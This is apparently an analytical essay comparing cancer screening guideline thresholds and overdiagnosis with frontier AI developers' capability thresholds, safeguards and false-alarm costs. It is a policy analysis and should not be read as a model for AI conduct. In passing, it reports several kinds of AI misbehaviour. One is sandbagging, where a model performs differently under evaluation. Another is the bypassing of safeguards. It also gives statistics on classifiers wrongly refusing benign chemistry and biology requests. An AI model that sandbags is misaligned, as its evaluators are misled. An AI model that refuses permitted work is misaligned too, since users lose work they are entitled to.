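# Cancer screening guideline revisions and the setting of AI capability thresholds

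## What screening panels and AI developers decide when they set a threshold

Cancer screening tests people without symptoms to find cancer while treatment can still change its course. The usual test for breast cancer is mammography, an X-ray of the breast. For prostate cancer it is the PSA test, which measures prostate-specific antigen, a protein, in the blood. Either test can lead to treatment that prevents a death, but it can also frighten a healthy person or lead to surgery for a cancer that would never have caused trouble. In the United States, the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel of experts in prevention and primary care, does much of the work of working out who should be tested, from what age and how often. It has changed its advice on both tests more than once since 2002.

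Companies that build the most advanced AI models face a similar decision. Many publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on severe risks such as AI help with biological weapons. In this framework, the company sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model must get stronger safeguards or the company must pause. Safeguards include filters on dangerous requests, limits on who gets access, and protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A company that sets the threshold too high may release a dangerous model with weak protection. If it sets the threshold too low, it spends time and money restricting a model that would have hurt nobody.

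The USPSTF has decades of practice and can draw on randomized trials with hundreds of thousands of participants, while AI developers have been writing threshold policies since 2023. Whether the panel's methods would work for them depends on how alike the two decisions are.

### What a positive result means

A screening test misses some people who have the disease and gives some false positives, which are positive results in people who do not have it. Its sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative.

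A patient with a positive result wants to know something else, namely how likely she is to be ill. That likelihood is the positive predictive value, and it depends heavily on how common the disease is among the people who take the test. Take 10,000 people, of whom 1% have the disease, and a test that is 90% sensitive and 90% specific:

- 100 people have the disease. The test flags 90 of them and misses 10.
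- 9,900 people do not have it. The test clears 8,910 of them and flags 990.

So 1,080 people get a positive result, and 90 of them are ill. The positive predictive value is 90 divided by 1,080, or about 8%. Eleven positives in every twelve are false alarms, from a test that gets nine people in ten right. In general, with prevalence standing for the share of people who have the disease:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

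Raising the test's sensitivity to 99% increases its predictive value only slightly, to 9%. Raising its specificity to 99% instead increases the predictive value to 48%, because the healthy group is so large that even a small error rate within it produces many false positives. If the original test is given to a group in which 10% have the disease, half of the positive results are correct. This is one reason why screening advice usually starts at a certain age. Older people are more likely to have the cancer, so a positive result is more likely to be correct.

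Unlike the invented test, which has a fixed accuracy, the PSA test gives a number, and doctors must choose the level above which to offer a biopsy, in which they take samples of the prostate with a needle. The large trials used levels from 2.5 to 10 nanograms per milliliter. A lower level catches more cancers but also flags more men who have an enlarged or inflamed prostate and no cancer. *Screening for Prostate Cancer* (2018), by the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, reports that two-thirds of the positive results in the first round of screening at five sites of a large European trial were false, so the predictive value was about one in three.

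False positives also accumulate when people repeat a test. In Sweden, where the trial used a low threshold of 3.0 and tested men every two years, more than 45% of the men who attended every round had at least one false positive within ten years. If the rounds were independent, a false-positive rate of about 10% per round would produce that total. But a man with an enlarged prostate tends to score high each time, so the true rate per round was probably higher.

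None of these figures measures overdiagnosis, the detection of a real cancer that would never have caused harm, because such a case counts as a true positive.

### The USPSTF's grades and how its advice has moved

The USPSTF considers both a test's accuracy and whether offering the test to a given group does more good than harm. It expresses its answer to the second question as a letter grade, which reflects the size of the net benefit (benefits minus harms, once both are on a common scale) and how certain the panel is about it.

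An A means the panel is highly certain that a service has a substantial net benefit. A B means the panel is at least moderately certain that the net benefit is at least moderate, but the service doesn't meet the standard for an A. The panel recommends that doctors offer services with either grade. A C means the net benefit is probably small, so the panel recommends offering the service selectively, based on the patient's circumstances and wishes. A D means the panel recommends against the service because it sees no net benefit or expects the harms to outweigh the benefits. An I, for "insufficient", means the evidence is too sparse, poor or contradictory for the panel to judge the balance of benefits and harms.

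Current advice includes most of these. In *Breast Cancer* (2024), the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) gave a B to mammograms every two years for women aged 40 to 74, because it concluded with moderate certainty that they have a moderate net benefit. For women aged 75 and over, it issued an I statement. No randomized trial had included women of that age. Simulation models suggested a benefit, but an analysis that used existing patient data to imitate a trial found none between 75 and 84. PSA testing for men aged 55 to 69 has a C, because the USPSTF judged the net benefit to be small for some men and thought that whether a man had any net benefit would depend on how he viewed the harms.

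A grade also decides who pays. Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, most private insurers must cover services with an A or a B at no charge to the patient. No such duty follows from a C, a D or an I. The line between B and C is therefore a threshold with money attached, even though the USPSTF does not consider cost when it assigns the letter. (Mammography is a partial exception. Congress told insurers to disregard the panel's 2009 advice, so women in their forties kept their coverage.)

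| Test | Year | Advice, with grade |
|---|---|---|
| Mammography | 2002 | Every 1–2 years from age 40 (B) |
| | 2009 | Every 2 years at 50–74 (B); individual decision at 40–49 (C); 75 and over (I) |
| | 2016 | Ages and grades as in 2009 |
| | 2024 | Every 2 years at 40–74 (B); 75 and over (I) |
| PSA test | 2008 | Under 75 (I); advice against at 75 and over (D) |
| | 2012 | Advice against at all ages (D) |
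| | 2018 | Individual decision at 55–69 (C); advice against at 70 and over (D) |

The starting age for routine mammography went from 40 to 50 and back to 40. These changes look bigger from outside than they do in the panel's own grades. In 2024, the USPSTF raised its grade for screening women in their 40s from C to B and left the rest of its main advice unchanged. Its advice on PSA testing changed more. The panel first made no recommendation either way for men under 75, then recommended against testing, and later left the choice to men aged 55 to 69.

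### Three kinds of AI threshold

In AI policy the word "threshold" can refer to a quantity of computing, a level of ability or an amount of risk.

A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Anyone with the records can check the number, and a developer can predict it before training starts. But it is a crude guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of computing. The closest equivalent in screening is age, which is easy to establish and good enough for deciding whom to examine.

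A risk threshold states how much expected harm is tolerable, which is closest to what people care about. Aviation has long used such thresholds. Airliner designers must show that a catastrophic failure of a system is extremely improbable, on the order of one in a billion flight hours. Risk thresholds are very hard to apply to AI because there is no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate the rate.

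A capability threshold lies between the two. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of the published frameworks, defines such thresholds as "descriptions of AI capability levels which would pose severe risk" and require strong new protections. A developer can test for an ability today without knowing how many people would want to abuse it. But the developer can only argue that the ability would lead to harm, and it has to make that argument when it writes the threshold.

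OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) specifies how large a harm must be to count as severe, but it doesn't set an acceptable probability for that harm. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model over a threshold needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a committee of OpenAI's leaders judges what is sufficient and advises the company's top management. OpenAI also tracks only capabilities it can measure. In 2025 it moved nuclear weapons to a list of topics for further research, partly because nobody can study their development fully outside classified settings.

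### What the current thresholds require

The three developers whose frameworks have the longest record all have a threshold for weapons that could cause mass casualties, but they word it differently.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. One threshold covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. For models at that level, the company plans to maintain existing protections, including classifiers (smaller models that screen for dangerous exchanges), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and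 security controls.

OpenAI's framework is older. Version 2 dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in a companion document on its legal duties, published in May. The framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches the High level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", enough to create a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same people could do using the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing the model, along with tighter security.

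Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, now in version 3.1, has Critical Capability Levels and, since April 17, 2026, Tracked Capability Levels. Google DeepMind (2025) reserves the critical levels for threats "that warrant the most rigorous governance and mitigation strategies". In the September 2025 version, a model reached the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gave actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale. A tracked level comes earlier and, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, triggers a proportionate assessment and response once a risk becomes significant. The update also raised the security standard for misuse risks, adding measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

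These wordings are hard to compare with a PSA level of 3.0 because each rests on an adverb or adjective ("significantly", "meaningful", "severe") that two careful experts could read differently. The thresholds also differ in their reference points. Anthropic's is a person's education, OpenAI's is the tools available in a particular year, and Google DeepMind's is expected harm, so its capability threshold is worded partly in terms of risk. A model could plausibly cross one of these thresholds and not another.

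Thresholds for AI research are closer to being numerical. Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities and automation of research is a plausible main cause. The baseline is the fastest extended progress seen without much help from AI. Doubling that rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's illustration, if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is higher still. One way to reach it is to sustain, for several months, a pace at which a full generation of improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

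The responses also differ, with the stricter response attached to the higher threshold. Anthropic, whose threshold is lower, plans ambitious security research, complete logs of its internal AI development, systematic tests of how its models behave, and risk reports reviewed by at least one outside party. OpenAI, whose threshold is higher, says it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A lower threshold therefore does not necessarily mean a more cautious developer, because caution also depends on the response. Anthropic also recommends a stricter list of measures for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to them alone.

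Two of these companies announced in 2026 that a model or a trend had reached one of their upper thresholds. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 filing in which Anthropic told investors that it had met the research threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the threshold can apply to the pace of a whole company's research as well as to the ability of one model. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company, although some parts of the work are becoming automated.

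The other case is OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and build working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against a wide range of well-defended critical systems. (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the defenders do not yet know about.) A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that it could not rule out this level for a coming model, Astra. On September 1, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

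### The two decisions side by side

Screening researchers can calculate a mammogram's predictive value because earlier trials and registries show how many 45-year-old women with a positive result turned out to have cancer. An AI developer, by contrast, tests one new model. OpenAI aims for evaluations with "high precision and high recall", which are other names for positive predictive value and sensitivity. Calculating either requires a collection of models whose true abilities are beyond dispute, some above the threshold and some below it. No such collection exists for the most dangerous abilities. As with the 10,000 people, though, a given test will produce mostly false alarms when few models are really near the threshold, and its positive results will become more credible as models in general improve.

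Developers also have to worry more than screening panels do that a test will miss capabilities the model has. OpenAI runs its evaluations on versions of a model that almost never refuse, with the best supporting software it has, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what attackers might later get out of the model. It also studies sandbagging, in which a model, unlike a blood sample, performs differently under evaluation than in real use.

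A positive mammogram leads to more imaging and perhaps a biopsy. Treatment comes only after a diagnosis, and the patient can decline it. OpenAI's written procedure follows a similar order. Automated evaluations come first, with scores fixed in advance that suggest a threshold may be near. Slower studies with human experts can follow, and the committee then weighs all the evidence. With Astra, though, OpenAI took many of its precautions before it had finished weighing the evidence. On August 7, more than three weeks before its final judgment, it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. It did not halt all development, and whether it should have is open to argument, because at that point it had only failed to rule out the Critical level and its framework ties a halt to a lack of specified safeguards.

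OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models intended for release, a hold on its largest planned training run of that kind, and monitoring that uses about a fifth as much computing as the work being monitored. OpenAI attributed the slowdown partly to Astra and partly to a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the threshold alone does not explain all of the delay and extra computing. If Astra had turned out to be less capable than feared, its share of both would have resulted from a false positive.

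The largest difference is who bears the errors. In screening, missed cancers and needless biopsies both happen to people the advice is meant to help. A 60-year-old man may suffer either, which is why the USPSTF can give PSA testing a C grade and leave the decision to him. When an AI developer misses a dangerous capability, the harm falls mainly on people who had no part in the decision. When it raises a false alarm, the developer is the first to lose, through delays, extra computing and lost sales. Users also lose, including security staff who would have used the model to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did.

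A false alarm that makes a developer pause needlessly may also harm the public. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the world may end up less safe. This argument is convenient for a company that would rather not pause, but Anthropic's policy limits its use somewhat. The company promises to delay development and release if it has, or will soon have, a model over its research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until the company can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

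## Counting the harm of acting too early as well as too late

A woman with a false positive mammogram usually learns within weeks that she has no cancer, but a woman with an overdiagnosed cancer never learns that hers was harmless. The tumor is real, she has surgery and perhaps radiotherapy, and ten years later she is well, just as she would be if the mammogram had saved her life. Neither she nor her doctor can tell which happened, so researchers can only estimate how many women are overdiagnosed by comparing large groups.

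### How screening panels came to count overdiagnosis

When a region starts breast cancer screening, the number of diagnoses should jump and then fall back, because the first mammograms find tumors that would otherwise have been found over the next several years. *Breast cancer incidence after the start of mammography screening in Denmark* (Olsen, Jensen and colleagues, 2003) reports this pattern in Copenhagen and Fyn county, where the incidence of invasive breast cancer peaked in the first round of invitations and dropped in later rounds.

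Lead time is the time between when screening detects a cancer and when symptoms would have led to its diagnosis. It can make screening look better than it is. Suppose a tumor would cause a lump when a woman is 66 and kill her at 72. If a mammogram finds it at 62 and treatment makes no difference, she still dies at 72, but she has survived ten years after her diagnosis instead of six. Now suppose she dies of a heart attack at 64 instead. Without the mammogram she would never have known about the cancer, so this is overdiagnosis. Finding a tumor that would never grow enough to cause symptoms, however long she lived, is also overdiagnosis.

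In the United States, much of the increase in diagnoses after screening began was lasting. Bleyer and Welch's *Effect of Three Decades of Screening Mammography on Breast-Cancer Incidence* (2012) gives the figures for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond a milk duct. In the late 1970s, before mammography was common, doctors diagnosed DCIS each year in 7 of every 100,000 women aged 40 or over, compared with 56 thirty years later. Many of these growths would never have spread, but doctors treated them anyway.

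That treatment is why the USPSTF names overdiagnosis as one of the chief potential harms of mammography, according to *Estimation of Breast Cancer Overdiagnosis in a U.S. Breast Screening Cohort* (Ryser, Lange and colleagues, 2022). A review of the harms for the panel's 2016 update found published estimates of overdiagnosis ranging from 0% to 54%. The estimates vary partly because researchers really disagree and partly because they use different denominators.

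### Estimates from trials, trends and simulations

A randomized trial gives the most direct estimate of overdiagnosis. Researchers invite one group for screening but not another, then wait until the lead time has passed. By then, any cancer that would eventually cause symptoms should have been diagnosed in both groups, so any remaining excess in the screened group is overdiagnosis. Most of the breast screening trials invited the control group for screening at the end, which caused overdiagnosis in that group too and narrowed the difference. In its 2012 report, the Independent UK Panel on Breast Cancer Screening therefore relied on three trials that had not done this, one in Malmö, Sweden, and two in Canada. It produced two estimates from the same data, 11% and 19%.

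An invented example shows how that can happen. One group of 1,000 women is screened from age 50 to 70, and another group of 1,000 is never screened. By age 70, doctors have diagnosed 60 cancers in the screened group, 40 of them through screening, and 40 cancers in the unscreened group. Over the rest of the women's lives, doctors diagnose 50 more in the screened group and 60 more in the unscreened group, bringing the totals to 110 and 100. Screening has therefore led to 10 overdiagnosed cancers. Those 10 equal 25% of the cancers found through screening, about 17% of the cancers diagnosed in the screened group by age 70, or about 9% of all the cancers ever diagnosed in that group.

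- Of the 110 cancers diagnosed in the screened group over the whole period, 9%.
- Of the 60 diagnosed during the screening years, 17%.
- Of the 40 found by screening, 25%.

A researcher who stopped counting at age 70 would see an excess of 20 cancers and might report 33% overdiagnosis. Half of that excess is due to lead time, meaning screening found those cancers earlier than they would otherwise have been diagnosed, and it disappears with longer follow-up. The UK Panel's 11% estimate is a share of the cancers diagnosed over the whole follow-up period, while its 19% estimate is a share of those diagnosed during the screening period.

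Bleyer and Welch instead looked at national trends, comparing 1976–1978 with 2006–2008 among women aged 40 or over. Early-stage diagnoses rose from 112 to 234 per 100,000 women a year, an increase of 122. If screening were catching dangerous cancers sooner, late-stage diagnoses should have fallen by a similar amount, but they fell by only 8, from 102 to 94. If the underlying amount of disease stayed constant, only 8 of the 122 extra early cancers would have become advanced, and the other 114 were surplus.

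The weak point is the assumption that the underlying amount of disease stayed constant. Bleyer and Welch removed a temporary rise that they attributed to hormone-replacement therapy, and let the baseline grow by 0.25% a year, the trend among women under 40, who mostly did not have mammograms. They estimated that 1.3 million women were overdiagnosed over 30 years, and that overdiagnosis accounted for 31% of all breast cancers diagnosed in 2008. Nobody can observe the baseline growth rate directly, and doubling it to 0.5% lowered the 2008 share to 26%. When they also started from the highest rate of late-stage cancer on record, the share fell to 22%.

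Falk, Hofvind and colleagues (2013), in *Overdiagnosis among women attending a population-based mammography screening program*, checked for lead time in a different way, using Norwegian records of 702,131 women invited for screening. They compared the excess of cancers while women were in the program with the deficit after they left it, when screening had already found some of the cancers that would otherwise have appeared. But their comparison group was women who had never attended, who may have had a different risk of cancer to begin with.

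Ryser and colleagues used simulation to find the combination of tumor behavior and test accuracy that best explained when cancers appeared in the records of 35,986 American women, which covered 82,677 mammograms and 718 cancers. In the best fit, a growing tumor was detectable but caused no symptoms for 6.6 years on average, and 4.5% of tumors would never have progressed. After adding the risk of dying from other causes at each age, they estimated that 15.4% of the cancers found by screening women every two years from 50 to 74 were overdiagnosed, with a 95% range of 9.4% to 26.5%.

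Tumors that would never have progressed made up 6.1 points of the 15.4. The other 9.3 points came from growing tumors in women who would have died of something else first. That second part depends heavily on age, and so the total rises from 11.5% at a first mammogram at 50 to 23.6% at a last one at 74. (The CISNET groups also produce overdiagnosis figures by simulation.)

| Estimate | Method | Share of which cancers | Result |
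|---|---|---|---|
| UK Panel | Trials | All those diagnosed from the start of screening to the end of follow-up | 11% |
| UK Panel | Trials | Those diagnosed during the screening years | 19% |
| Bleyer and Welch | Trends | All those diagnosed at 40 or over in 2008 | 31% |
| Ryser and colleagues | Simulation | Those found by screening at 50–74 | 15.4% |

The estimates differ even more when both are expressed as a share of the cancers found by screening. Bleyer and Welch's 31% is a share of all cancers, including those that women noticed themselves. If screening had found 60% of the total, 31% of all cancers would be about half of those found by screening, more than three times Ryser and colleagues' estimate. Ryser and colleagues argue that comparisons of incidence tend to exaggerate overdiagnosis, and in their simulation the chance of a rate above 30% is only 1%. But that 1% depends on the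 simulation having the right structure. When they left out tumors that never progress, their estimate dropped to 10.9%. Their data are also limited in that half of the women had only one mammogram.

Estimates of the balance of benefit and harm vary even more, because researchers also disagree about how many deaths screening prevents. The UK Panel calculated that inviting 10,000 women for 20 years from age 50 would prevent 43 deaths and lead to 129 overdiagnosed cancers, or three for each death prevented. *Benefits and harms of mammography screening*, which adopted Bleyer and Welch's 31%, estimated 15 overdiagnosed women per 1,000 invited, close to the panel's 13. A later cohort study, *Benefits and harms of breast cancer screening*, found 1.25 overdiagnosed women for each death avoided. It also cites a European working group that estimated 4 overdiagnosed women and 7 to 9 deaths avoided per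 1,000 women screened, or about two deaths avoided for each overdiagnosis. Only a small part of the gap arises because the European group counted women who were screened, while the UK Panel counted all women invited, including some who did not attend.

### From the PSA test to incontinence and impotence

The harm overdiagnosis does to a patient is easier to see with prostate cancer. A man has a high PSA result, a biopsy finds cancer, and he has surgery or radiotherapy. The treatment may leave him with urinary, sexual or bowel problems, "all from a cancer unlikely to threaten survival", as *Paradigm Shifting Research*, a review of studies in urologic cancer, puts it. The USPSTF's 2018 statement estimated that about one in five men who have their prostate removed develop long-term incontinence, and two in three have long-term erectile dysfunction.

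A British trial called ProtecT tested how much men gain in return. PSA testing had led to a diagnosis of localized prostate cancer in 2,664 men, as Spohn and Grosu (2024), in *Fünfzehn-Jahres Ergebnisse nach Monitoring, Operation oder Strahlentherapie aufgrund eines Prostatakarzinoms*, recount, and the trial assigned 1,643 of them at random to surgery, radiotherapy or active monitoring. Men in the monitoring group had regular checks and could switch to treatment if the cancer progressed. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* gives the results after a median of 15 years:

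| | Monitoring (545 men) | Surgery (553 men) | Radiotherapy (545 men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer | 17 (3.1%) | 12 (2.2%) | 16 (2.9%) |
| Cancer spread to other organs | 51 (9.4%) | 26 (4.7%) | 27 (5.0%) |
| Clinical progression | 25.9% | 10.5% | 11.0% |

The differences in deaths are small enough to be due to chance. In each group, about 97% of the men did not die of prostate cancer within 15 years. Treatment halved the proportion of men whose cancer spread. By these figures, about 21 men would need surgery instead of monitoring to prevent one case of metastasis over that time.

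The side effects weigh against that. *Modelling the lifetime cost-effectiveness of radical prostatectomy, radiotherapy and active monitoring* reports that over six years surgery harmed sexual function and continence more than monitoring did, and radiotherapy harmed sexual and bowel function more. The groups did not differ in general health, anxiety or depression.

ProtecT did not compare screening with no screening, so it gives no rate of overdiagnosis. Over a third of the men turned out to have intermediate- or high-risk cancers, which made the trial a harder test of monitoring than one limited to low-risk men would have been. But it showed that a diagnosis need not lead straight to treatment. A man on monitoring still has the worry and the appointments, but if his cancer is harmless, he may avoid treatment and the incontinence it can cause. The harm done by overdiagnosis therefore depends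 on both how often it happens and what doctors do next.

### When an AI capability would have led to no harm

When an AI developer decides that a model has reached a capability threshold, or that it cannot rule this out, it begins the response its policy calls for. If the model lacks the capability, the decision is a false positive. If the model has the capability but would have led to no harm with ordinary safeguards, the decision is the counterpart of overdiagnosis.

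Both kinds of overdiagnosed cancer have a rough equivalent among AI capabilities. A capability can be like the tumor that never grows. For example, a model might help with one step in making a weapon when nobody who wants the weapon can manage the other steps. A capability can also be like the tumor in a patient who dies of a heart attack before the tumor causes harm. Defenders may fix the software flaws a model could have exploited before any attacker uses it. A rival may also release an equally able model with weaker protection, in which case harm may still occur but restricting the first model does not prevent it.

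The release of Claude Mythos Preview shows how hard it is to recognize such a case. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not offer the model to the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software first. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, supported the decision, citing the thousands of serious vulnerabilities the model had already found, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

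The capability was real, so the trigger was probably not a false positive. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute found a step up over earlier models, with a significant improvement on simulated attacks that take many steps. Skeptics argued, in effect, that this was overdiagnosis. As the research group Epoch AI described their argument in June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks, and its launch had led to no catastrophe. Epoch AI's own review found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

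GPT-5.5 is the nearest thing here to an unscreened control group, but it is a poor one because two models with the same benchmark scores may differ in what an attacker can do with them. The period was also far too short. Even a full year without a catastrophe would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to three a year. Nor can the outcomes after a model is restricted show whether the restriction was needed, because an absence of attacks would be expected whether the safeguard worked or was unnecessary. Cancer researchers have the same problem with each treated patient, but they can compare thousands of patients, while AI developers have had only a handful of triggers.

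### What AI safeguards have cost so far

The harm done by a needless trigger is easier to measure than how often needless triggers occur. That harm includes refusals of legitimate requests, extra computing, delayed releases, security work and lost sales. Every figure below comes from a safeguard that may have been justified, so the figures show how much harm a needless trigger would do but are not evidence that any of these safeguards was unnecessary.

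In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, the stricter of the two it had used up to then, without having determined that the model needed it. Its policy required the stricter standard for any model that it could not yet show to be sufficiently far below the threshold, and it also wanted practice with the protections before they became essential. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust them if further tests cleared the model. This was like starting treatment while waiting for a biopsy result. The standard brought more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the model's weights and limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems. Anthropic did not say how much the security work cost.

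ASL-3 also brought classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and their drawbacks have been measured. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes training small models on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. With these classifiers, the system refused over 95% of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 14% without them. It also needed 23.7% more computing and refused 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic. That increase was about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, and Anthropic noted that it was not statistically significant.

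The successor system adds much less computing, roughly 1% according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. A simple probe reads internal activity that the main model has already computed, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In a month of real traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, or 500 in every million.

Averages like these hide how unevenly wrongful refusals affect different users. Sharma and colleagues found that the first classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5% of easier chemistry questions and 26% of harder ones. Such blocks would constantly interrupt a working chemist but never someone planning a holiday. *BioFirewall* (2026), which tested how models respond to biological sequences, found the same kind of burden outside Anthropic's own measurements, along with large differences between models. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage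 with 82.8% of toxin sequences and 37.6% of benign ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% and 6.6%. Sonnet 5 therefore refused about six percentage points more of the toxins, but nearly six times as many benign sequences.

Claude Fable 5 is the largest case so far. Anthropic released it to the public on June 9, 2026, nine weeks after restricting Mythos Preview. Approved partners received the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted, as Claude Mythos 5. When Fable 5's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that most biology and chemistry requests would go to the weaker model for now.

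Outside testers, who ask harder questions than the average user, triggered the classifiers more often. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected their results. On one composite index, about 8% of tasks went to the weaker model, and on a test of long professional tasks the safeguards intervened in about 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the combined system scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the diverted questions and 56% when the testers counted each diversion as a failure. The first score better reflects what users of Anthropic's own apps would get, because those apps diverted requests automatically. A developer connecting directly to the model would get a plain refusal unless they had turned on the fallback.

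Two months later, Anthropic narrowed the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that diversions on biology fell by about 85% in testing, while harmful requests and research that could serve both medicine and weapons still generally triggered the classifier. If the narrower version stops everything it should, at least that share of the original biology diversions were false alarms. This is a higher share than the two-thirds at the European PSA screening sites, though a diverted question is a much smaller harm than a needless biopsy. Anthropic had expected many false alarms, but argued that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months.

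The US government caused the biggest interruption to Fable 5. On June 12, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of the model's safeguards, it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and the public could not use Fable 5 again until July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the alarm was mistaken, because several weaker models could find the same software flaws and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one working exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. If the argument is right, all of Fable 5's users lost 19 days of access over a capability that was already widely available. The classifier that followed blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

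### Costs without a figure, and the size of a catastrophe

No published figure covers the most important losses. Some biologists must have worked more slowly because a weaker model answered them, but nobody has estimated how many experiments or treatments that delayed. Nobody has counted the flaws that security staff outside Project Glasswing would have found with Mythos Preview in the nine weeks before Fable 5. Fable 5's classifiers then blocked much of that work. There is little evidence on how many users move to competitors with weaker safeguards, which would reduce the safety gained. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between models, who said its users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Nobody has estimated how often triggers are needless, whereas cancer researchers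 have spent decades arguing about the equivalent figure for screening.

Anthropic argues that these harms are small compared with what it is trying to prevent. It accepted the false alarms on biology because misuse of Fable 5 in that field could be catastrophic. Rough numbers support the argument. Suppose acting needlessly costs $200 million and a catastrophe would cost $200 billion, enough to count as severe under OpenAI's framework. Acting is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points, even without counting deaths. Safeguards are also easier to undo than surgery. Anthropic restored access for most of its biology users within two months, while a man who becomes incontinent after a needless operation may stay that way.

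The same arithmetic would justify almost any restriction, since a developer can always suppose that it lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a thousand. The USPSTF advises against PSA testing from age 70 after counting the biopsies and operations that follow from it, although advocates of screening could have argued that no number of needless biopsies outweighs a death. AI safeguards may also lead to deaths if they slow the search for a treatment or leave a hospital's software open to attack. And if the catastrophe is severe enough, the arithmetic can justify a safeguard even when nobody has shown that a less burdensome one would fail. Anthropic's first classifiers could have passed the one-in-a-thousand test while needing 23.7% extra computing, but their successors do the same job with about 1% extra.

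## Testing whether acting on a result changes outcomes

The one-in-a-thousand calculation assumes that acting on a result prevents some harm. Doctors once made the same assumption about the PSA test. The test spread through the United States from the late 1980s, but the two big trials that began in 1993 had no results on deaths until 2009.

### Why panels ask for deaths prevented

In each of the three largest PSA trials, doctors diagnosed more prostate cancer among the men invited for testing. In the European trial, 10.2% of invited men had a diagnosis after 13 years, compared with 6.0% of those not invited. That gap would have appeared even if early treatment did nothing, because more testing finds more cancer. Longer survival after diagnosis doesn't show that treatment works either, since lead time and overdiagnosis both lengthen it.

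*Multi-marker risk-based screening for prostate cancer* reports that its algorithm performed better than the PSA test alone, but says researchers must also show that treatment after a positive result reduces deaths.

Screening trials assign people at random to be invited or not, and count deaths from the cancer in both groups, including people who ignored the invitation. Leaving those people out can change the conclusion. In a trial in Quebec, reported in 2004, screening appeared to cut prostate cancer deaths by 62%, but that figure came from comparing men who had been screened with men who hadn't. When researchers compared the groups as originally assigned, they found no significant effect. This didn't show that screening was useless, because so many men had not followed their assignment.

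### The three large PSA trials

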